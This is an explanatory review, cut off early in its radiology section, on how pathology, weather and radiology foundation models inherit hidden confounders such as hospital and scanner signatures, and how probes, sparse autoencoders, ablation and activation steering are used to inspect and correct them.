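# Reliability, steerability and interpretability of domain foundation models in science and medicine

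## What domain foundation models are and how they are inspected

A domain foundation model is a large neural network pretrained on broad data from one scientific or medical field and then reused for many tasks in that field. Such models exist for microscope slides of tissue, X-rays, gene expression, DNA, weather and simulated fluids. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete in itself and serves as the common base for many task-specific models.

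A foundation model can score well on average and still fail in ways that the average doesn't show. Researchers therefore also examine its activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for an input, and sometimes change them to see how the output changes.

### Pretraining, embeddings and heads

Pretraining is the long first phase of training. In self-supervised pretraining, the network solves a task whose answers come from the data themselves, so nobody has to label anything. *OpenMidnight* (Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues, 2026) gives a clinical example from pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue. The team cut about 25 million small square images, or tiles, from about 12,000 digitised slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of cancer data. Training uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. The student receives crops of a tile, some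 with patches hidden, and training pushes its outputs towards those the teacher computes from large crops of the same tile with nothing hidden. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

After pretraining, the developers freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change, and use it to compute an embedding for each tile, which is a vector that summarises the tile. A head is a small network, sometimes a single layer, that turns embeddings into one kind of prediction. Training it requires only a modest set of labelled examples. Grandhi and colleagues train heads on frozen embeddings for 16 classification datasets and four segmentation datasets, where the task is to outline structures in the tissue.

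A whole slide yields many tiles, so an intermediate step must combine them. The pipeline in *A Clinical-grade Universal Foundation Model for Intraoperative Pathology* (2025), used for diagnosis during surgery, represents each tile as a vector of 2,560 numbers. A small module learns how to weight each tile and combines the weighted vectors into one for the slide, which a single layer turns into a diagnosis. Developers can also retrain the whole network for a new task. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) places this at the resource-intensive end of a range that starts with rewording a prompt.

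Weather models mostly pretrain on forecasting. Aurora, a 1.3-billion-parameter model introduced in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024), was trained on over a million hours of weather and climate data to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. An encoder converts temperature, pressure, wind and other fields into an internal representation, a processor moves that representation forward in time, and a decoder converts it back into physical fields. For longer forecasts, the model takes its own output as the next input. In *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2025) kept all of Aurora frozen and trained an extra decoder for each water-cycle variable missing from its pretraining, such as soil moisture or runoff. Each extra decoder has about 300,000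 adjustable weights and, like a tumour head on a pathology model, makes its prediction from the main model's internal representation.

Bommasani and colleagues warn that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects. When embeddings are frozen, a head receives only the embedding, so if two tiles, one with a tumour and one without, have the same embedding, every possible head gives them the same answer. An embedding can also contain information that the task doesn't need. Self-supervised training favours any feature that helps to match crops of the same tile, including the tint of the stain as well as the shape of the nuclei. Grandhi and colleagues vary stain and colour at random during pretraining, which should make tint less useful for matching. Any information about tint that remains in the embedding is available to every head, and a head will tend to rely on it wherever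 tint and diagnosis correlate in its training examples.

A system built on a faulty base model does not always inherit the fault, since its head can give zero weight to the faulty part of an embedding, and retraining the whole network can remove the fault. But when several systems do inherit it, they make errors on the same cases. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) studies this problem as outcome homogenization, where the same people may receive the wrong result from every system that shares the base model. The base model can also inherit defects itself. OpenMidnight's pretraining began from the weights of DINOv2, which Meta trained on ordinary images, so a defect could in principle have entered before the model was trained on any tissue slides.

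### How such models become unreliable

A confounder is a property that correlates with the answer in the data without being the reason for it. Suppose a training set has 100 slides from each of two hospitals, and 90 of hospital A's slides contain tumours but only 10 of hospital B's do. The rule "hospital A means tumour" is then right for 180 of the 200 slides, though it does not use the tissue. On a new set of 200 slides in which half of each hospital's slides contain tumours, the same rule is right for 100, no better than chance.

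The change between those two sets is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Here the relation between hospital and diagnosis changed. In other cases the inputs change, for instance when a laboratory buys a new scanner or a storm exceeds anything in the historical record. Bodnar and colleagues faced both kinds of shift when they adapted Aurora to air pollution. The European service that supplied their data updates its system often, and the response to COVID-19 changed the emissions that cause pollution.

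Calibration concerns the probabilities that a model attaches to its answers. A model is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% turn out as predicted. Grandhi and colleagues measure the shortfall with the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts $n$ predictions into groups by confidence and compares, in each group $m$ of size $n_m$, the share of correct answers with the average confidence:

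$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

In an example set of 100 predictions, 60 have an average confidence of 0.90, and 45 of those are correct, an accuracy of 0.75. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60, and 24 are correct, an accuracy of 0.60. Weighting each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the predictions gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A low calibration error does not prove that a model predicts well. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that assigns every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify which patients are more likely to have it.

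Models of physical systems can also produce output that no real system could. A network trained to minimise its average error has no built-in obligation to conserve mass. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, test forecasts against two textbook relations. Mass continuity requires that air flowing together horizontally must leave vertically,

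$$\nabla_h\cdot\mathbf{v}_h+\frac{\partial\omega}{\partial p}=0,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_h$ is the horizontal wind, $p$ the pressure and $\omega$ the vertical velocity in pressure units. Hydrostatic balance, $\partial p/\partial z=-\rho g$, ties the fall of pressure with height $z$ to the density $\rho$ of the air and to gravity $g$. The amount by which a forecast violates an equation is its residual. A residual of exactly zero would be too strict a demand. ERA5, the European reconstruction of past weather on which many of these models train, does not satisfy hydrostatic balance exactly either, and around a hurricane the balance itself is only approximate.

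Contamination is a fault in the test that occurs when benchmark examples, or closely related ones, were already in a model's pretraining data, so that a good score partly reflects familiarity. In pathology, the overlap usually involves images without their labels, which is less serious than if the labels were included but can still favour one model over another. Models pretrained on TCGA, such as OpenMidnight, may have this advantage on any benchmark that draws on TCGA. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) therefore lists the disclosed pretraining data of each model it compares and marks the models whose data overlap with a benchmark. For models trained on private archives, outsiders depend on what the developer discloses.

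### Reading activations

Most methods of inspection rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the proposal that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. An activation $\mathbf{h}$ is then roughly a weighted sum, $\mathbf{h}\approx\mathbf{b}+\alpha_1\mathbf{d}_1+\alpha_2\mathbf{d}_2+\dots$, where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of one concept and $\alpha_j$ measures how strongly that concept is present. The hypothesis makes concepts simple to read and edit, but it probably doesn't hold for all of them. Time of year, for example, runs in a circle, since December adjoins January, and a circle needs at least two coordinates. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on language models, describes methods that look for planes and curved surfaces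 instead of single directions.

Superposition means encoding more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap. For example, a plane can encode three concepts along directions 120 degrees apart: $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring negative values recovers the right answer. If the first two concepts are present together at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two appears at half its strength. The scheme loses little accuracy as long as few concepts occur at once. Superposition also explains why single neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron that represents the first coordinate of this plane responds to all three concepts, and interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

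The simplest instrument is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to read a labelled property from the activations of a frozen network. For a yes-or-no property it computes

$$p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and training adjusts only the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. With $\mathbf{w}=(2,-1)$ and $b=-1$, the activation $(2,1)$ gives $\sigma(2)\approx0.88$ and the activation $(0,1)$ gives $\sigma(-2)\approx0.12$. Mathematically this is the same thing as a one-layer head, and pathologists' benchmarks use it as one. *Domain-Specific Foundation Model Improves AI-Based Analysis of Neuropathology* (2025) calls linear probing the standard way to evaluate self-supervised models. As a tool of inspection, a probe targets a property that no user asked the model to predict, such as the hospital. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in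 *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers placed in the hidden layers, and add that the detection of information leaves open how the network uses it. A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the property may be present in a form that no linear rule can read.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network, trained on a large collection of activations, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each of those directions, together with how strongly it is active on an input, is a sparse feature. The TopK version that MacMillan and Ouellette use has the form

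$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}=\text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{b})\bigr),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\boldsymbol{\alpha}+\mathbf{b},\qquad \mathbf{e}=\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a score for every feature in the dictionary. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The columns of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its score and adds the results. The reconstruction error $\mathbf{e}$ is what this sum misses, and training minimizes its average squared length. A larger $k$ reduces the error but leaves more features per input for a person to interpret. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ has length 1, because otherwise doubling a direction and halving its score would give the same result, and the scores of different features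 would not be comparable.

For a two-dimensional example, let the dictionary hold three directions, $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2=(0,1)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3=(0.6,\,0.8)$, with $\mathbf{b}=0$, $k=1$ and an encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each direction. The activation $\mathbf{h}=(2.6,\,4.3)$ has the scores 2.6, 4.3 and 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 4.3 = 5.0. TopK keeps only the 5.0, so the reconstruction is $5\,\mathbf{d}_3=(3,4)$ and the error is $(-0.4,\,0.3)$, which has length 0.5. The SAE outputs zero for $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$, although the activation has large components along both. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. Features are also unlabeled, so researchers name each one after looking at the inputs on which it is most active, and the name remains a hypothesis until somebody tests it on other inputs.

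### Changing activations

Ablation tests whether an output depends on a feature. The researcher removes the feature, or replaces an activation with its average over many inputs, then runs the rest of the network as usual and compares the outputs. In the example just given, removing $\mathbf{d}_3$ means subtracting $5\,\mathbf{d}_3$ from the activation, which leaves $(-0.4,\,0.3)$. If the feature's average strength over the data is 2, setting it to that average gives $(0.8,\,1.9)$, which the later layers are more likely to have received as input in training.

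Both of these edits keep the reconstruction error in place. If the researcher had passed only the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers, the activation would have moved from $(2.6,\,4.3)$ to $(3,4)$ before any feature was edited, and a change in the output could have come from that shift or from the edit. Even an ablation that keeps the error can miss a feature that the model uses. If an output equals the larger of two coordinates and both are 1, deleting either one leaves the output at 1. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point about networks with redundant pathways.

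Steering changes activations while the model runs in order to shift the output in a chosen way. With an SAE the researcher scales one feature. MacMillan and Ouellette multiply its strength by $1+\gamma$ and add the old reconstruction error back. For $\gamma=0.1$ the example's strength rises from 5 to 5.5 and the activation becomes $(2.9,\,4.7)$. Without an SAE, a common choice of steering direction is the difference between the mean activations of two groups of inputs, one with the property ($+$) and one without it ($-$):

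$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i\in +}\mathbf{h}_i-\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i\in -}\mathbf{h}_i,\qquad \mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+c\,\mathbf{v}.$$

The number $c$ sets the strength of the intervention. Suppose two chest X-rays with fluid around the lung have activations $(4,1,1)$ and $(2,1,1)$, and two without it have $(1,2,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$. The means are $(3,1,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$, so $\mathbf{v}=(2,0,1)$. Adding half of $\mathbf{v}$ to the activation $(1,2,0)$ gives $(2,\,2,\,0.5)$.

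Suppose the third coordinate is 1 if the image came from a portable machine and 0 if it did not. Both patients with fluid happened to have portable images, so the steering direction includes the type of machine as well as the disease, and steering along it changes both. Steering can also set the third coordinate to 0.5, which corresponds to no real machine. In general, a steering direction includes any difference between the two groups, including confounders, and a steered activation may not resemble any that a real input would produce.

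### Encoded, used, steerable, correct

These tools test different things, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the next. A probe tests whether a property is encoded, meaning that it can be read from the activations. Ablation is the usual test of whether the property is used, meaning that the output depends on it. A property is steerable if changing it in the activations shifts the output as intended. Checking whether the shifted output is also correct requires a standard outside the model, such as a biopsy, a measured wind speed or a conservation law.

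Lamsiyah and colleagues give a three-coordinate example that distinguishes what a model encodes from what it uses. Their numbers are abstract but can be read as activations in a pathology model. Slide A has the activation $(2,0,1)$ and slide B has $(0,0,0)$. The first coordinate differs between two hospitals, and the tumour score is the sum of the second and third, so A scores 1 and B scores 0. Suppose that both scores are correct. A probe can identify the hospital from the first coordinate without error, but setting that coordinate to zero leaves A's score at 1 because the score does not include it. The model therefore encodes the hospital but does not use it for this score. Another head on the same embedding could give the first coordinate a large weight, so an unused confounder in a shared model still matters.

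Copying A's component along the direction $\mathbf{v}=(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ into B changes B's activation to $(1,1,0)$ and raises its tumour score from 0 to 1. This counts as successful steering because the score changes by exactly as much as it differs between the two slides. But the model distinguishes A from B by the third coordinate, which the edit did not change. The edit instead copied the hospital signal from A's first coordinate into B's second, which is normally idle. Successful steering along a direction therefore does not prove that the model normally uses that direction.

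The new score for slide B is also wrong, because B contains no tumour. A researcher can catch this error using the pathologist's label, but other edits have no label to check against. If a researcher strengthens a hurricane inside a weather model, there is no observation of the stronger storm to compare with the forecast. Conservation laws can still rule out an impossible result, but a forecast can satisfy all of them and describe a storm that would never have formed.

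## Pathology models that encode which hospital a slide came from

Tissue images carry traces of the hospital that produced them, and every pathology foundation model tested for these traces encodes them. A simple classifier can usually identify the hospital from the embedding of a single tile. This becomes harmful when a prediction head uses the hospital information to make a diagnosis. Several groups have tried to prevent this by recolouring the images, correcting the embeddings, retraining the models or deleting sparse features.

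### How a laboratory marks its slides

Before a pathologist examines a biopsy, a laboratory cuts it into thin sections, stains them and scans them. The usual stain is hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), a pair of dyes that turn nuclei blue-purple and the surrounding tissue pink. Laboratories differ in section thickness, dye strength and scanner optics, all of which change the image without changing the disease. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) lists surgical technique as another source of variation. In self-supervised pretraining, a model can learn to encode all of these differences along with features of the tissue.

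The benchmark dataset Camelyon contains lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals used the same type of scanner, and the other two each used a different one. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) plotted the embeddings that one model, Phikon-v2, computes for image tiles from these slides. Embeddings from the three hospitals with the same scanner merged into one cloud, while those from the other two formed separate clouds. Much of the variation that a benchmark attributes to the hospital in this dataset is therefore probably due to the scanner. The team also clustered the embeddings without labels and compared the clusters with the hospitals and with the diagnoses, using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The index was 0.46 for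 the hospitals and 0.00 for the presence of metastasis.

Another dataset, PLISM, contains images of the same tissue under 13 staining conditions on seven scanners, so researchers can separate the scanner's effect from the stain's. When Filiot and colleagues compared scanners using a single stain, the embeddings from each scanner formed clouds of similar shape in different positions, roughly as if each scanner added its own constant vector.

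A classifier head can use the hospital information in such a vector as a shortcut wherever hospital and diagnosis correlate in its training slides. In a June 2026 announcement, BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where part of Kömen's team works, described a classifier that had associated a hospital with healthy tissue. It confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile from that hospital as normal.

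### Predicting the hospital from the embedding

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how much ten models encode. They took 2,000 tiles from TCGA, covering cancers of the breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach from five medical centres. For each available combination of cancer and centre they drew ten slides, and from each slide ten tiles. They then trained a logistic regression to name the centre from the frozen embedding.

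Predictions of which centre a tile came from were correct for 99.3% of tiles with Phikon-v2, 98.7% with Phikon and 95.6% with UNI. Nine of the ten models had accuracies between 93% and 99%, and the other, an older model, reached 69%. Always guessing the most common centre would have been correct for 25% of tiles. Predictions of cancer type were less accurate, at 83% for Phikon-v2 and 71% for UNI, even though each cancer in the set came from a different organ.

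De Jong and colleagues also tested whether the centre causes errors. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a tile the most common label among the training tiles closest to it, so they could identify which tiles produced each wrong answer. They limited this test to breast and colon cancer, the two types that all five centres had supplied. If a model ignored the centre, about one in five of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. All ten models exceeded that share, and for Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre. This links the errors to the hospital signature, but the test is unfavourable to the models because a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the whole embedding and cannot learn to ignore part of it, as a trained head can.

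Some of the signature may come from individual slides rather than hospitals. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, tested seven models on nine prostate biopsies from nine patients, all from one institution. A classifier could still identify which slide a tile came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. In a study with few slides per hospital, a model that recognizes the slide or the patient can therefore appear to recognize the hospital.

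*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* tests Gleason grading, which sorts prostate tissue by the architecture of its glands. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 can determine whether a patient receives treatment or surveillance. The seven models reached 72% to 80% accuracy when training and test tiles came from the same slide, but only 47% to 60% when the test tiles came from a new slide. HistoEncoder's embeddings identified the source slide best, and it also graded new slides best, at 59.7%. Virchow2 encoded the slide less strongly and reached 47.2%. HistoEncoder's developers trained it only on prostate tissue, which may explain its lead, and nine slides are too few to rank models. But the result shows that a strong slide signature in the embedding does not necessarily mean poor performance on new slides.

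### The robustness index and its two scales

De Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index to measure whether biology or the medical centre does more to organise an embedding. One takes a set of $n$ tiles with known class and centre, finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each tile by cosine distance, and divides the number of neighbours with the same class by the number from the same centre:

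$$R_k=\frac{u_1+u_2+\dots+u_n}{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_n}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the number of neighbours that share the class of tile $i$, and $v_i$ is the number that share its hospital. For example, with $k=5$, a tumour tile from hospital A might have as neighbours two tumour tiles from A, one tumour tile from B and two healthy tiles from A. Three neighbours share its class and four share its hospital, so this tile alone would give 3/4 = 0.75. A value above 1 means that neighbours share a tile's class more often than its hospital. With $k=50$, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

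The ratio cannot reach infinity on De Jong and colleagues' data, although they describe that as its ideal value. Some neighbours would come from the same centre by chance even if an embedding contained no trace of the centre. With perfect grouping by class, the mix of cancers and centres in their 2,000 tiles would give a ratio of about 4.

Kömen and colleagues use a different index under the same name in PathoROB, a public benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. It ignores neighbours that share both class and hospital, since these fit either explanation. It compares the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital, $S$, with the number of a different class from the same hospital, $D$. The published scores lie between 0 and 1 and read naturally as the share

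$$R=\frac{S}{S+D}.$$

In the example, $S=1$ and $D=2$, so the share is 0.33, and the point of balance is 0.5 instead of 1. The two versions can give very different results. If a tumour tile from A had 50 neighbours, all from A, with 48 tumour tiles and two healthy ones, the older ratio would be 48/50 = 0.96, close to its threshold, while the newer index would be 0.

PathoROB's scores are therefore on a different scale from the 2025 values. Ebbert and Della Corte give a range of 0.463 to 0.877 for 20 models. On the new scale, 0.877 means that about seven of every eight informative neighbours share the tile's class. Applying the old threshold of 1 to these scores would wrongly suggest that the hospital dominates in every model. No formula converts one index into the other, because the newer one excludes neighbours that the older one counts twice. Both remain in use. *Benchmarking histopathology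 foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) applies the older ratio with $k=25$, which makes its values hard to compare even with the original ones.

The newer index also has a weakness, because it ignores any tile with no informative neighbour among its nearest $k$. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* reports that only 10% to 46% of Camelyon tiles contribute, depending on the model, so the index scores each model on a different set of tiles. The first informative neighbour typically appears at rank 149, far beyond the 11 neighbours that the index examines on this dataset. The paper proposes a margin that uses the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind, however far they are from the tile. The margin is positive if the neighbours with the same class from other hospitals are closer on average than the others.

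The margin ranks the 20 models almost as PathoROB's index does, with a rank correlation of 0.95, so the missing tiles have little effect on the ranking. But the margin also gives a value for every tile, and its average over the worst tenth of tiles is negative for all 20 models. It is zero or below on 13% of tiles for Virchow2, which shares the highest median, and on 99% for Hibou-L. Models with higher median margins also lost less accuracy when linear heads were exposed to a shortcut in training, which links the geometry of an embedding to the errors of a trained head.

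On Camelyon, 12 of the 20 pathology models score lower on PathoROB's index than DINOv2-B, a network trained on ordinary photographs, which scores 0.56. DINOv2-B recognises tumours less well than any of them, but it also encodes the hospital less.

### Recolouring tiles and correcting embeddings

The easiest remedies leave the foundation model unchanged. Stain normalisation recolours each tile to match a reference slide before the model sees it. This reduces differences in dye but does little about differences in scanner sharpness or section thickness. Batch correction adjusts the embeddings using statistics from each hospital, for instance by subtracting the hospital's average embedding from that of each of its tiles. If a scanner adds a constant vector to every embedding, the subtraction removes it.

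Subtracting each hospital's average can also remove the signal of disease. Suppose a tumour adds 1 to one coordinate, and tumours appear in 90% of hospital A's slides and 10% of hospital B's. The hospitals' averages on that coordinate are then 0.9 and 0.1. After subtraction, a tumour slide from A is at 0.1 and a healthy slide from B is at −0.1, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.2. Biologists who remove batch effects from single-cell data face the same problem. The method also needs a collection of tiles from each new hospital before it can correct any of them, and the mix of diseases in that collection affects the correction.

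Kömen and colleagues found that combining such corrections with a more robust model considerably reduced diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them. Ebbert and Della Corte, describing these results, report that performance still fell across medical centres when stain normalisation and batch correction were used together. So neither remedy alone can be relied on at an unseen hospital.

Developers can also train the head on more varied slides. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours in controlled staining and scanning experiments. The foundation models, especially UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, handled the variation well, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. Such evaluations seldom trace a loss of accuracy to a measurable property of the stain. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining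 variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by simulating stains with known properties and recording how performance changes.

### Fine-tuning the models

Filiot and colleagues argue that adjusting a model's finished embedding can reduce the scanner's effect but not remove it entirely. They scanned 480 tissue samples on five machines each and tested whether the embedding of a small tile from one scanner could retrieve the same tissue from the others. Neighbouring tiles looked almost identical, so the embedding had to ignore the scanner and still preserve fine detail. In the model H-Optimus-0, this ability emerged only in the last few layers, and the final layer reached a mean average precision of 0.91, where 1 is perfect retrieval. After fine-tuning, the final layer reached 0.99, and the model attained comparable retrieval about eight layers earlier.

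Their fine-tuning needs no diagnostic labels and changes the foundation model's own weights. They applied it to ten models and compared each fine-tuned model with its original version on PathoROB and on Patho-Bench, a set of slide-level tasks including tumour grading, mutation prediction and survival prediction. The table gives the average PathoROB index over three datasets and the average Patho-Bench score over 63 tasks, in percent.

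| Model | PathoROB, original | PathoROB, fine-tuned | Patho-Bench, original | Patho-Bench, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 54.6 | 58.0 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 | 0.918 | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 54.4 | 56.8 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | 54.5 | 56.7 |
| AquaViT | 0.793 | 0.875 | 56.2 | 57.1 |
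| H0-mini | 0.814 | 0.868 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 53.3 | 55.0 |

Mascaret, a fine-tuned version of Midnight-12k, leads this ranking, and GenBio-PathFM leads among the original models. The comparison does not include Atlas 2, which Aignostics released in January 2026 and presents as state of the art on PathoROB. Aignostics helped build that benchmark, so an independent test of the claim would be valuable.

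Fine-tuning did not reduce average accuracy in these tests. Filiot and colleagues report a 43% rise in overall performance, but they calculated it from the models' ranks on three benchmarks. The scores themselves rose much less, from 54.9% to 56.6% on Patho-Bench and from a correlation of 0.398 to 0.411 in predicting gene expression from tissue. Some models did worse on particular tasks after fine-tuning. The accuracy of linear heads on tile-level tasks fell from 86.3% to 85.5% for UNI2-h and from 83.5% to 82.4% for H0-mini. A hospital that needs one specific test should therefore compare the original and fine-tuned models on that test.

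The evidence from unseen hospitals is encouraging but indirect. None of Camelyon's five hospitals took part in the fine-tuning, yet afterward the clusters in Phikon-v2's embeddings matched diagnoses instead of hospitals. Their adjusted Rand index fell from 0.46 to 0.01 for the hospital and rose from 0.00 to 0.67 for metastasis. Phikon improved far less on the same slides. Its index for metastasis rose from 0.011 to 0.244, and its clusters still matched hospitals more closely than diagnoses. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that PathoROB does not directly measure whether a head for a specific task, such as predicting survival, keeps its accuracy when the laboratory changes.

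A lighter alternative is to keep the original weights fixed and train a small adapter. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained one on strongly altered images. Models built on its features showed fewer signs of dataset-specific information, and the team suggests that these features may be more robust across domains.

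### Removing sparse features

If the scanner and the disease occupied different sparse features, a developer could delete the scanner features and keep the disease features. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried this on prostate cancer samples from their own archive in Hamburg. They trained an SAE with 3,840 features on embeddings from H0-mini. They then trained a linear classifier to tell two acquisition protocols apart, using 8,141 samples scanned under both, and ranked the features by their weight in this classifier. They set the highest-ranked features to zero and, using slides from only one protocol, trained a head on the remaining features to predict relapse within five years.

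The team tested the head on both protocols and on four others not used in training, which differed in how the laboratory prepared or digitised the tissue. The scores below are AUROC values in percent. AUROC is the probability that the head assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who relapsed than to one who did not, so guessing gives 50.

| Input to the relapse head | Two familiar protocols | Four unseen protocols |
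|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 68.4 | 61.4 |
| All 3,840 sparse features | 69.3 | 60.9 |
| 256 features removed | 69.6 | 61.0 |
| 3,500 features removed | 69.2 | 62.2 |

Removing features raises the score on unseen protocols by 0.75 points, but only after 91% of them are removed. A developer would normally choose how many to remove by testing on familiar data. Here that would mean removing 256, which does slightly worse on unseen protocols than the original embedding. The benefit was also uneven, and on unusually thin sections removing 3,500 features lowered the score from 60.5 to 58.6.

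When Witte and colleagues removed up to about 1,000 features at random as a control, the protocol organised the embedding almost as strongly as before, while targeted removal weakened its influence. The ranking therefore finds features related to the protocol. But this control measures the geometry of the embedding and not relapse prediction, so it does not show whether the head improved because the scanner's signature was removed or because a head with only 340 inputs overfits less. All six protocols came from one archive, so *EXPOSE* tests unfamiliar preparation and scanning but not an unseen hospital.

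Deletion worked much better on a fault that a pathologist can see. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, a preprint of June 2026, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on Virchow2 embeddings of more than 120 million tiles. The SAE has 40,960 features, 30 of them active on each tile, and explains over 80% of the variance of the embeddings. Five features responded to tissue folds, which are caused by slide preparation. They built a training set in which folds occurred with healthy tissue and a test set in which folds occurred with tumours. A classifier trained on this training set found 99.0% of tumours in validation slides with the same bias but only 61.2% in the test set. Switching off the fold features during testing, without retraining, raised this to 95.0%.

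This is direct evidence that the classifier used the folds and that removing them corrected most of its errors. However, the conditions were favourable because the researchers had created the shortcut themselves and could recognise its features by eye. A hospital's stain and scanner affect every tile, and the results of *EXPOSE* suggest that their signature is spread over far more features than the folds were.

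### Steering pathology embeddings

Kim and colleagues also strengthened features and built an image generator that turns an altered embedding back into a picture of tissue. When they strengthened a feature that pathologists had linked to lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, the generated images filled with lymphocytes. This supports the pathologists' interpretation of the feature, but the generator learned from the same tiles and embeddings as the SAE, so its images are not an independent check on what real tissue would look like.

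Their most ambitious experiment imitates a cancer therapy in which doctors multiply a patient's own tumour-fighting lymphocytes and return them to the body. The team raised ten lymphocyte features in the tumour regions of slides from 76 breast cancer patients and passed the altered embeddings to a head that predicts survival. The predicted risk fell clearly, but the shift is much more modest than the published p-value of about $4\times10^{-31}$ implies. That p-value does not fit the published test statistic. A Mann–Whitney $U$ of 3,827 with 76 patients in each group corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0005, and to a higher risk for the original slide in 66% of all pairs of an original and an altered slide.

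The embedding is therefore steerable, in the sense that increasing the lymphocyte features lowers the predicted risk. No patient received the simulated treatment, so the new prediction is untested. It may be wrong, because the survival head orders about 70% of comparable pairs of patients correctly and learned from patients whose lymphocytes had arrived in the tumour naturally. In those patients, a dense infiltrate may accompany a milder disease without causing longer survival. Kim and colleagues present the method as a way to generate hypotheses before a trial, not to replace one.

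## Radiology models and control over the reports they write

A radiology report generator writes several sentences of free text, any of which can contain an error, whereas a pathology head usually returns a single label or risk score. Researchers have found sparse features in report generators that correspond to findings such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and strengthening these features changes the reports. But the changes often affect unrelated findings too, and even a precisely targeted change can make a correct report false.

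### From an X-ray to a report

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) describe MAIRA-2, a report generator from Microsoft Research, in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. An image encoder trained on X-rays and a small adapter turn each image into 1,369 vectors, in the same format the language model uses for tokens, the short pieces that make up its text. The language model, which has 32 layers and 7 billion weights, then writes the findings section of the report one token at a time, based on the images, the accompanying text and the tokens already written. The input can include a side view, the reason for the examination, and an earlier X-ray and report from the same patient.

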